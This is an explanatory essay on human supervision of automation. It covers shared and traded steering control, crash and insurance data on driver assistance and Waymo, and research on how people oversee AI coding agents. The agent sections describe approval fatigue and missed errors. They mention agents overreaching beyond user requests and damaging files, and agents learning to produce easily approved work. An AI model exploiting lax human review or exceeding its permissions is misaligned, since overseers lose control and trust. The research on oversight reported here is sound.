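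The United States has no comparable federal standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB notes that no minimum safety standards covered adaptive cruise control, lane centring, collision warnings or automatic braking when Ford built the two cars that crashed in 2024. In April 2026, it was still asking NHTSA to require better driver monitoring. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but this usually means waiting for evidence from cars already on the road, which in Tesla's case included at least 13 fatal crashes.

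## Should the person be kept active or relieved of the task?

Designers use alerts to keep a driver attentive in a job with almost nothing to do. They can change the job instead. The car can leave the driver some of the steering, hand the whole task back from time to time, or handle emergencies itself so that the driver doesn't have to take over within two seconds.

### Steering together

In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the steering wheel at the same time, and their torques add up. It is called "haptic" because the driver feels through the hands which way the automation is steering. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) starts from a common guideline that a person should interact with the automation continuously and keep final authority over it.

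The simplest version works like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the automation wants. Let θ be the wheel's actual angle, θₐ the angle the automation wants, K the stiffness of the spring and T the driver's torque. The tyres also push the wheel back towards the centre, with a torque of s for each degree. When the wheel is still, these torques cancel out:

T + K(θₐ − θ) − sθ = 0

If the driver lets go in a bend, T is zero and the wheel settles at K/(K + s) of the angle the bend requires. If the driver wants to swerve while the automation is set to go straight, θₐ is zero and the driver must apply a torque of (K + s)θ. The table uses an angle of 20 degrees and sets s at 0.1 newton-metres per degree.

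| Spring stiffness K (Nm per degree) | Wheel angle in the bend with no hands on it | Torque needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no automation) | 0° | 2 Nm |
| 0.1 | 10° | 4 Nm |
| 0.4 | 16° | 10 Nm |

The soft spring keeps the driver involved because the car won't get round the bend alone, but the automation does only half the steering. The stiff spring does most of the steering, but the driver has to overpower it in an emergency. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, a torque of 10 newton-metres takes a force of about 53 newtons at the rim, slightly more than UN Regulation No. 79 allows for overriding lane keeping.

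Designers can reduce this trade-off by adding a separate torque that keeps the car following the bend, or by stiffening the spring only as the car nears the edge of its lane. But if the car can get round the bend by itself, the driver can let go of the wheel again.

Earlier studies cited in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) found that haptic shared control improves lane keeping and reduces workload. *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* reports that the guidance can also make up for some of what a driver misses during a glance away from the road. This helps if the driver was going to look away anyway, but it also gives the driver less reason to keep watching the road.

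The main drawback of haptic shared control is that the driver and the controller can steer against each other. *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) points out that a driver whose intention differs from the controller's has to fight its torque. *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness* lists sudden avoidance manoeuvres, sharp bends and lane changes as typical causes of conflict. The extra resistance is most dangerous when the driver is swerving around an obstacle.

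### Shared control against traded control

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a rural road, repeatedly pulling into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic. The simulator held the speed at 50 km/h, so they controlled only the steering.

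After one manual drive, each person made four drives with shared control and four with traded control, each lasting about 100 seconds. With traded control, the driver got full control by applying more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, a light touch. The automation gradually resumed control once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

On every automated drive, the automation failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards them without warning. The driver had to prevent the collision.

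| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Longer by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Greatest steering torque by the driver | Higher by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Lower by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Average conflict between the two torques | No clear difference |
| Smoothness of the car's path | No clear difference |

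These results favour shared control, but the reaction times probably exaggerate its advantage. With shared control, the researchers measured reaction time up to the moment the driver's torque opposed the automation's. A driver who is already holding the wheel firmly will resist an unexpected turn almost at once, perhaps before noticing the motorcyclist. Time to collision is a fairer measure because it works the same way in both arrangements, and by that measure the advantage was much smaller.

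Drivers also rated their experience after each drive. With shared control, they felt safer and more in control, trusted the car more, and had a stronger sense of working with it. They felt responsible for the driving in both arrangements, and these ratings did not differ significantly. George and colleagues treat the comparisons as exploratory because they had not predicted how the ratings would differ. They also did not correct for the chance that some differences would look significant by luck.

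Feeling in control can also be misleading. Drivers tended to report more control on the drives where they reacted later, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. This may be because a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge.

Drivers reported drawbacks with both designs. Some found the handovers in traded control abrupt and had to readjust after them, and one felt less responsible when disengaged from the wheel. Under shared control, another driver felt forced into certain moves and so also felt less responsible. With both designs, drivers were less likely to feel that the car understood them when the two torques conflicted.

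The experiment tested how easily people can correct automation, not whether shared control keeps them watching. The researchers had warned the drivers that the system might fail, and it failed eight times in about 14 minutes, so nobody had time to become complacent. The traded version was also deliberately basic, with no sound or warning when control switched, and a better version might have closed much of the gap.

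Lucas Suryana, one of the lead researchers, draws a bolder conclusion in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026). One of the propositions accompanying this Dutch doctoral thesis, which are meant to provoke debate, is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a smooth and reassuring car will weaken the driver's sense of responsibility even when the driver shares the steering. But "only" seems too strong, because people can feel responsible without constant fear, as most drivers do when steering by hand on a quiet road.

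### Letting drivers adjust the steering

Some cars on sale already offer a simpler form of shared steering. With Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, a driver can move the car to one side of its lane without switching off lane centring. The same movement makes Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop steering. The Tesla driver then has to switch the system back on, while Super Cruise can resume by itself once the driver has returned the car to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

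IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of these four makers' systems. The users watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and answered questions about what they would do. In one video, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was running along the lane line. In another, the pickup and its trailer wove in and out of its lane before the car passed.

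Drivers whose systems allow cooperative steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would pass the steady trailer with their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely with the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer towards one side of the lane, by 26% with the steady trailer and 29% with the weaving one. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about whether they would take their hands off the wheel.

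Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers avoid touching the wheel when they know they will have to switch the system back on. But most owners in both groups thought their own system allowed cooperative steering, which weakens this explanation. Drivers may have picked up the habit without understanding the reason, or Ford and Nissan owners may differ from Tesla and GM owners. The survey also recorded intentions, and respondents watching a video of a weaving trailer had no phone to distract them, as they might when driving.

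Cooperative steering can help only if the driver tries to steer. BlueCruise allows this, but neither driver in the two fatal crashes of 2024 turned the wheel before impact.

Keeping the driver active also takes away some of the relief that people buy automation for. Someone with tired arms or a sore back gains little from a car that needs constant help with the steering. This may not matter on a short drive in heavy traffic, but over five hours of motorway, a driver relieved of some of the work might arrive less tired and more alert.

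### Taking turns

Another way to keep people involved is to give them the whole task for part of the time. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in their 1992 experiment in which software took over tracking, fuel management or gauge monitoring for ten minutes at a time. They split the 24 participants into four groups of six. Three of the groups went through this cycle four times:

1. Ten minutes doing all three tasks by hand.
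2. Ten minutes with one task automated and the other two still manual.
3. Ten minutes doing everything by hand again.

Each of these groups had a different task automated. The fourth group had no automation and did a single unrelated task during the middle ten minutes.

Automating tracking helped people with the tasks they still did by hand, but the benefit shrank with practice. In the first cycle, people monitored the gauges more accurately when the software took over tracking. By the later cycles, this advantage had disappeared. Accuracy may have reached its ceiling, but automation no longer improved response times either, even though they could still have been faster.

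The researchers found no lasting decline in performance when people took the automated task back. Their performance in the third step did not differ significantly from their performance in the first, or from that of the group without automation.

This result is reassuring about brief spells of automation, but the study could easily have missed a short period of poor control just after the person took over, which is when a crash is most likely in a car. The researchers scored tracking by its root-mean-square error over a whole ten-minute block. If a person's error doubled for the first 40 seconds after taking over and was normal for the remaining 560, the score would rise by only about 10%, which would be hard to detect with six people in a group.

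Results from ten-minute cycles may also not hold after hours or months of automation. The participants had been tracking the target by hand ten minutes earlier, so they had no time to lose the skill. They knew from the fixed routine that manual control would return, and two other tasks kept them busy until then. A driver who has used lane centring every day for a year has had time to form other habits, and may have to take over without notice. Parasuraman and colleagues left open whether the benefits would survive longer cycles and whether a drawback would appear.

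A follow-up experiment published in 1996 is the best evidence for having the person and the automation take turns. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people supervise automated gauges while doing the other two tasks. After 40 minutes, when most people were catching few failures, some of them monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. When the automation came back, they caught more of its failures than people who had not monitored by hand. A period of manual work can therefore improve supervision as well as preserve skill.

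A car could copy this by handing over the steering about every 20 minutes on a quiet, straight road. But if a driver's steering is unsteady for 40 seconds after each handover, as it was in the simulator study by Merat and colleagues, three handovers an hour would produce two minutes of unsteady driving. The car can make these handovers where it is safe, which it cannot do in an emergency. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how much better the driver watches the road afterwards, and nobody seems to have measured this over months of ordinary driving.

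### Emergencies without a rescuer

Both designs still rely on the driver to intervene when something goes wrong. The alternative is a car that can handle the most urgent problems without the driver's help.

Automatic emergency braking relieves the driver of the task for a few seconds at a time. It does not need an attentive supervisor, and the driver has no handover to manage. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a promise to fit it to nearly all their US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes).

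Automatic emergency braking is limited because it starts late to avoid false alarms. A car travelling at 40 mph can just stop in time if it starts braking at 7 metres per second squared when it is 1.3 seconds from an obstacle at its current speed. At 70 mph, it would still hit the obstacle at 45 mph. At motorway speeds, emergency braking often makes a crash less severe without preventing it.

A car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, the controlled stop in the UN's ten-second rule, when its driver doesn't respond or when it can no longer drive safely. In the simplest version, the car stops in its own lane. A more capable car changes lanes and stops on the hard shoulder, or carries on slowly to the next exit.

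Stopping in the lane requires the least from the car, which matters if a sensor has just failed, but it leaves a stationary vehicle on the road, like those the two BlueCruise drivers hit. Reaching the hard shoulder is usually safer for everyone, but the car must be able to detect what is behind and beside it, and to steer after the fault. A manufacturer that wants to relieve the driver therefore has to pay for backup sensors, steering and brakes that will hardly ever be used.

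A lorry that the sensors miss won't trigger the manoeuvre. Emergency braking probably won't help either, since it often depends on the same sensors.

### The insurers' record

Insurance claims allow a rough test of which systems prevent crashes. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States.

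Cars with features that warn the driver or brake in an emergency have fewer insurance claims. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 in which the benefits grew with the number of these features. According to the Australian motoring site GoAuto, claims for damage to other people's property fell by 13% with a basic set and by 39% with a comprehensive one. Claims for injuries to other people fell by 9% and 21% respectively. The comprehensive sets also included newer versions of the technology, so the number of features does not explain the whole difference.

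Partial automation has a much weaker record. IIHS (2024) summarises two studies of the same Nissans and BMWs, one by HLDI using insurance claims and one by IIHS using police reports from 17 states.

| System on the Nissan Rogue | Claims for damage to others | Police-reported front-to-rear crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% fewer | 49% fewer |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | No further benefit | 54% fewer |
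| The same, with lane centring as well | No further benefit | 62% fewer |

Jessica Cicchino, who analysed the police reports, concluded that other features of the cars or their drivers were responsible for the apparent benefit of lane centring, although the last column seems to show that each addition helps. She found that the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use lane centring. Below 37 mph, the Nissan system centres the car only when it is following another vehicle. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

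Adaptive cruise control may have helped in the BMWs. Cars with it had 25% fewer claims for damage to others, while those with only collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer. Adding lane centring did not significantly reduce claims further.

These findings don't rule out a benefit from partial automation, because neither study could tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash. Suppose that 20% of a car's crashes happen on motorways and that drivers use the system for half their motorway miles. If the system prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise happen while it was on, total crashes would fall by only 5%. The cars in these studies were also between five and eleven years old. A harmful effect would be just as hard to detect in total crashes, so the data can't show that partial automation is safe either.

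IIHS president David Harkey calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats", which is a fair description of the evidence so far. The safety benefit came from functions that can act without an attentive supervisor, and lane centring, which needs one, added no clear benefit.

### Waymo's record

Driverless taxis relieve the people in the car of even the need to intervene. Waymo has published the most data, and IIHS has independently checked part of the record.

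| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | More than 270 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, from 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those that injured someone | Those that a person would normally report to the police |
| Difference from human drivers | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Roads | Human benchmark for surface streets | No motorways |

Waymo's overall figure comes from a Fortune article, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 crashes with injuries. Together, the two figures imply that its cars were in about 185 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,030.

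*Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), compares the crash rates of driverless Waymos and human drivers. During the study period, Waymo had to report even tiny bumps to the regulator, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the rates comparable, the researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and counted only those for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 of 372 driverless crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities.

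Those judgements are subjective, but they probably don't explain the result. Waymo's rate would have matched the human one only if about 203 of the 372 crashes had counted, more than three times as many as the researchers chose.

Other differences are harder to remove:

- Nearly half of the counted Waymo crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. The researchers had no mileage for each type of road, so they could not adjust for this.
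- About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This makes the 81% reduction in injury crashes look better than the car's driving alone would justify.
- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A sober and attentive person would be harder to beat.
- The study relied on Waymo's own mileage, since companies do not have to report it.

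The results also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and about the same number per mile in Austin, where it had driven little. Nobody died in the Waymo crashes, but we can infer almost nothing about fatal risk from this. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one-in-three chance of none.

Even with these caveats, the difference on city streets is too large and consistent to dismiss. But it does not prove that cars in general become safer when people stop supervising them, because Waymo's cars have expensive sensors, detailed maps and a limited area to drive in, and an ordinary car would have none of these.

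The figures also provide little information about motorways, where Waymo had several incidents in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, as it had after similar incidents in May. It reported no collisions or injuries.

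A minimal risk manoeuvre would not have helped if the cars did not detect that the road was closed. Remote staff might have helped, but only if a car had requested it or somebody had been watching. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, told Fortune that Waymo changes its software so often that past mileage may not reflect how the current car performs. He also objected to calling the cars autonomous, because people work behind the scenes. At Waymo, those people mostly have seconds or minutes to decide.

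### A test for designers

A designer can choose between these approaches one decision at a time. If a slow person takes longer to respond than the shortest time they could realistically get, a person should not make that decision.

| Decision | Shortest time budget | Slow response | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the steering when lane centring drops out at 70 mph, one degree off course | 1.6 s | Over 2 s for someone looking away | The car, or a driver who is already steering |
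| Brake for a stationary vehicle first visible 150 m ahead at 70 mph | 2.5 s | Some supervisors never brake | The car, or a driver who is already driving |
| Take over when a Level 3 car asks | 10 s | 15 s on a motorway, 26 s in a simulator | The driver, if the car can stop safely by itself |
| Take over for a planned exit, with a minute's notice | 60 s | 26 s | The driver, with the same fallback |
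| Choose a way around a parked van while stationary | Minutes | Several seconds | A passenger or remote assistant |

In the first two rows, a person can be responsible for the decision while driving but not while only supervising. Manual drivers respond to sudden events in about a second, which is within the time available in both rows, though with little to spare in the first. If the car can't reliably detect stationary vehicles at 70 mph, its maker should not let it take over from the driver at that speed.

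Lowering the speed can change the answer. At 45 mph, a driver who first sees the stationary vehicle from 150 metres has six seconds to start braking instead of 2.5. An earlier warning would also help.

The slow response has to be measured in people in the condition that the design allows. If drivers may read, the test group should be reading, and they should already be used to the system. The group also needs to be large. If all 26 drivers in an experiment respond in time, up to 11% of all drivers could still be too slow, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 are too slow would take about 3,000 drivers with no late responses. Few manufacturers will run a test that large, so a decision that barely passes should have a fallback too.

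A person needs correct information as well as time. The Waymo car in Austin was stationary when it sent its query about the school bus, so the agent did not have to answer within two seconds, but the answer was still wrong.

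## Do people supervise software agents any better?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as finding a bug in a website, changing the code and running tests. Many agents can ask a person to approve each step. The agent waits for an answer, so that person has much more time to decide than a driver approaching a stationary lorry. A developer can spend ten minutes reading a single command, so if people still approve dangerous commands, lack of time is not the main reason.

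### Goal, plan and action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a password reset feature for a website's customers. The work has three layers.

| Layer | Example | Closest equivalent in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Let customers reset their passwords | Destination |
| Plan | Add a form, email a link, write tests | Route and manoeuvres |
| Action | Edit one file or run one command | Steering and braking |

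The developer can change the goal, revise the plan, refuse an action or interrupt the agent while it works. In practice, people mostly decide what to do and leave the agent to decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions, using a language model to classify the decisions made in them. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

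A software agent's layers are less distinct than those of a robot with separate slow and fast networks, because the same language model often writes the plan and chooses the actions. Unlike a car, an agent can usually pause between actions, and people can undo much of what it does. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reversible actions, such as clearing a draft, from compensatable ones, such as sending a mistaken message that a second message can correct. Other actions, such as completing a payment, are irreversible.

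When a mistake only wastes work, the supervisor can use the same formula as the plant operator looking for leaks, √(2c/(fL)). Suppose a check takes two minutes (c), the agent goes wrong once in 100 steps (f), and each step after a mistake takes a minute to redo (L). The formula then gives √(2 × 2/(0.01 × 1)), or a check every 20 steps.

Checking afterwards is useless if an agent has deleted the only copy of a database. The supervisor should check every irreversible action before it happens, unless the risk is too small to justify the effort. A sensible supervisor would therefore ignore most actions and read a few very carefully, but requests for approval often look alike.

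### Code that looks right

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check an agent's finished work. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom recalled accepting plausible output and realising only later that they had not examined it.

In the main experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew some Python used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an error that the automatic checks caught, and one with an error that they missed. The order varied from person to person. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they saw the results for their first three solutions before starting the second round.

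One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers recorded what participants inspected and ran, what they asked the agent, and whether they fixed the hidden error. Participants also rated their own thoroughness and their confidence in the result. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, and a watch recorded their heart activity and breathing.

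| Tasks with a hidden error in which people... | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the automatic checks | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the error | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the error | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the error | 28% | 51% |

The share of hidden errors that people fixed rose by about 24 percentage points, from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They were no more likely to check, but they were better at recognising errors when they came across them. The increases in the second and third rows could be due to chance.

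This is the opposite of complacency, but the agent made mistakes in four of the six tasks and participants had just seen their own results, so they had good reason to become suspicious. The experiment can't show what happens after an agent has done mostly correct work for months. Success also varied widely by task, from 8% for one hidden error to 75% for another.

A smaller comparison suggests that suspicion fades quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

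Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the hidden error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. Neither gaze nor heart activity reliably distinguished success from failure, so a camera like those that monitor drivers would probably not have helped. Successful participants spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

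### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, made a broader argument, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". It has four steps:

1. People need to supervise agents while they work, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance and finished output can hide mistakes.
2. The job demands too much attention. The supervisor has to follow a long, fast record of actions while pursuing their own goal, and stops reading what they approve.
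3. Relying on agents also erodes the knowledge and critical thinking that supervision requires.
4. If developers train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals will teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve.

The evidence is strongest for the second step. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some participants in the Python experiment made the same assumption about tests.

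The evidence for the third step is less direct, and includes people's own reports of losing skills and studies of AI use in other kinds of work. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but it measured connectivity during assisted writing, not a lasting loss of the ability to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step only as a potential feedback loop.

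Much of the rest is an analogy with Bainbridge's process plants, where operators lost skills they no longer practised. Skill seems to matter here too. In the Python experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. But these results don't show that using agents reduces skill. People with more experience of agents did not do significantly worse, although a study of 36 people could miss a modest effect.

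Developers may be getting less practice at writing code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. In 25% of sessions, people wrote all the code they kept. But over eight months, the share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99% of the kept code grew from under 20% to over 50%.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The difference is real, but people might still learn which actions deserve attention.

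### How often people approve and interrupt

Developers change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes the growth in automatic approval partly to accumulating trust, but notes that the software asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to change the setting.

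Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work afterwards in another 46%. The interruption rate was stable over the months of the study. This is consistent with Anthropic's figures, because a stable average across all users can hide changes in individual users as they gain experience.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take single actions but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

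To test how carefully people read approval requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

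The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than most users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. That check has been the default for new sessions on several of its plans since August 2026.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they approve agents' actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. This is reasonable for a familiar, harmless command. But people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than people who did not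 (70% against 43%), so knowing the risks does not seem to be enough to make people check.

### Why more interruptions may not mean more attention

The encouraging interpretation of Anthropic's usage data is that experienced users stop reading routine requests and watch for real problems instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this view, describing oversight as changing form rather than disappearing.

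But interruptions could rise without any change in attention. Someone who reviews each action before it runs can refuse a bad one, while someone who approves actions automatically has to interrupt the agent to stop it. When people switch to automatic approval, objections that would have been counted as refusals are therefore counted as interruptions.

Longer turns also give people more to interrupt. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, one instruction led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. Experience with the tool is different from expertise in the task, but if turns lengthened by the same amount as people gained it, an increase from five to nine interruptions per 100 turns would be a decrease from one to 0.75 per 100 actions.

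The number of mistakes also matters. The table combines Anthropic's interruption rates with invented numbers of mistakes, on the assumption that every interruption stops one mistake.

| Per 100 turns | New users | Experienced users, same tasks | Experienced users, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious mistakes | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Share of mistakes stopped | 50% | 90% | 30% |

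Researchers need to measure the share of serious mistakes that people stop before any lasting harm, and compare new and experienced users on similar tasks. They should also count how often people interrupt an agent that is doing nothing wrong, because someone who interrupts at random will stop some mistakes by luck.

Calculating that share requires finding the mistakes that users missed. Reviewers could audit a random sample of sessions, or researchers could plant harmless errors at random moments. Anthropic tested approvals this way by planting a dangerous command, but the test did not cover interruptions by experienced users working on their own projects.

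### Remedies for approval fatigue

The most obvious remedy is to ask for fewer, more meaningful approvals. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version of this with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

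The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, while those who judged every action blocked about 60%. People with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

Better timing may help in other ways. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. They checked either only at the end or also at intermediate points chosen to minimise the expected total time. The intermediate checks made tasks 13.5% faster, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study shows that catching mistakes early saves work, but it does not show that people would still read the requests carefully after hundreds of them.

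Asking people to approve plans rather than commands is also promising, because they reject 39% of plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this rate does not show that they catch dangerous actions more often.

Another option is to confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, and let it act there without asking permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer permission requests. The figure doesn't measure how much attention people pay to the remaining requests, but a correctly set up sandbox needs less human attention anyway.

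Making actions reversible gives people more time to correct a mistake, but they still have to notice it. Yang and colleagues built an interface that labels which actions a user can undo, and compared it with an ordinary chat interface in a study of 37 people. With the new interface, participants felt more able to recover from errors and trusted the agent more. Both interfaces replayed the same outcomes, so the study could not test whether people repaired more mistakes. The extra trust might also lead people to check the agent less.

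Summaries could help if they explained what an action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve four of the survey's seven kinds of action without checking them. This may be because careful people do both, and Wu and colleagues leave future studies to test whether previews lead to better decisions.

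Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. If the supervisor misses one, an employer could respond with a break or more training. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention but did not test whether they improve it. If supervisors' suspicion fades after one correct result, as it may have in the Python experiment, employers would have to plant errors very often.

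Measuring one person's attention this way would also be slow. Estimating a catch rate to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, can take about 96 planted errors, or more than four months at one per working day. A team of 20 could collect that many in a week, enough to judge the team's oversight without ranking its members. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.
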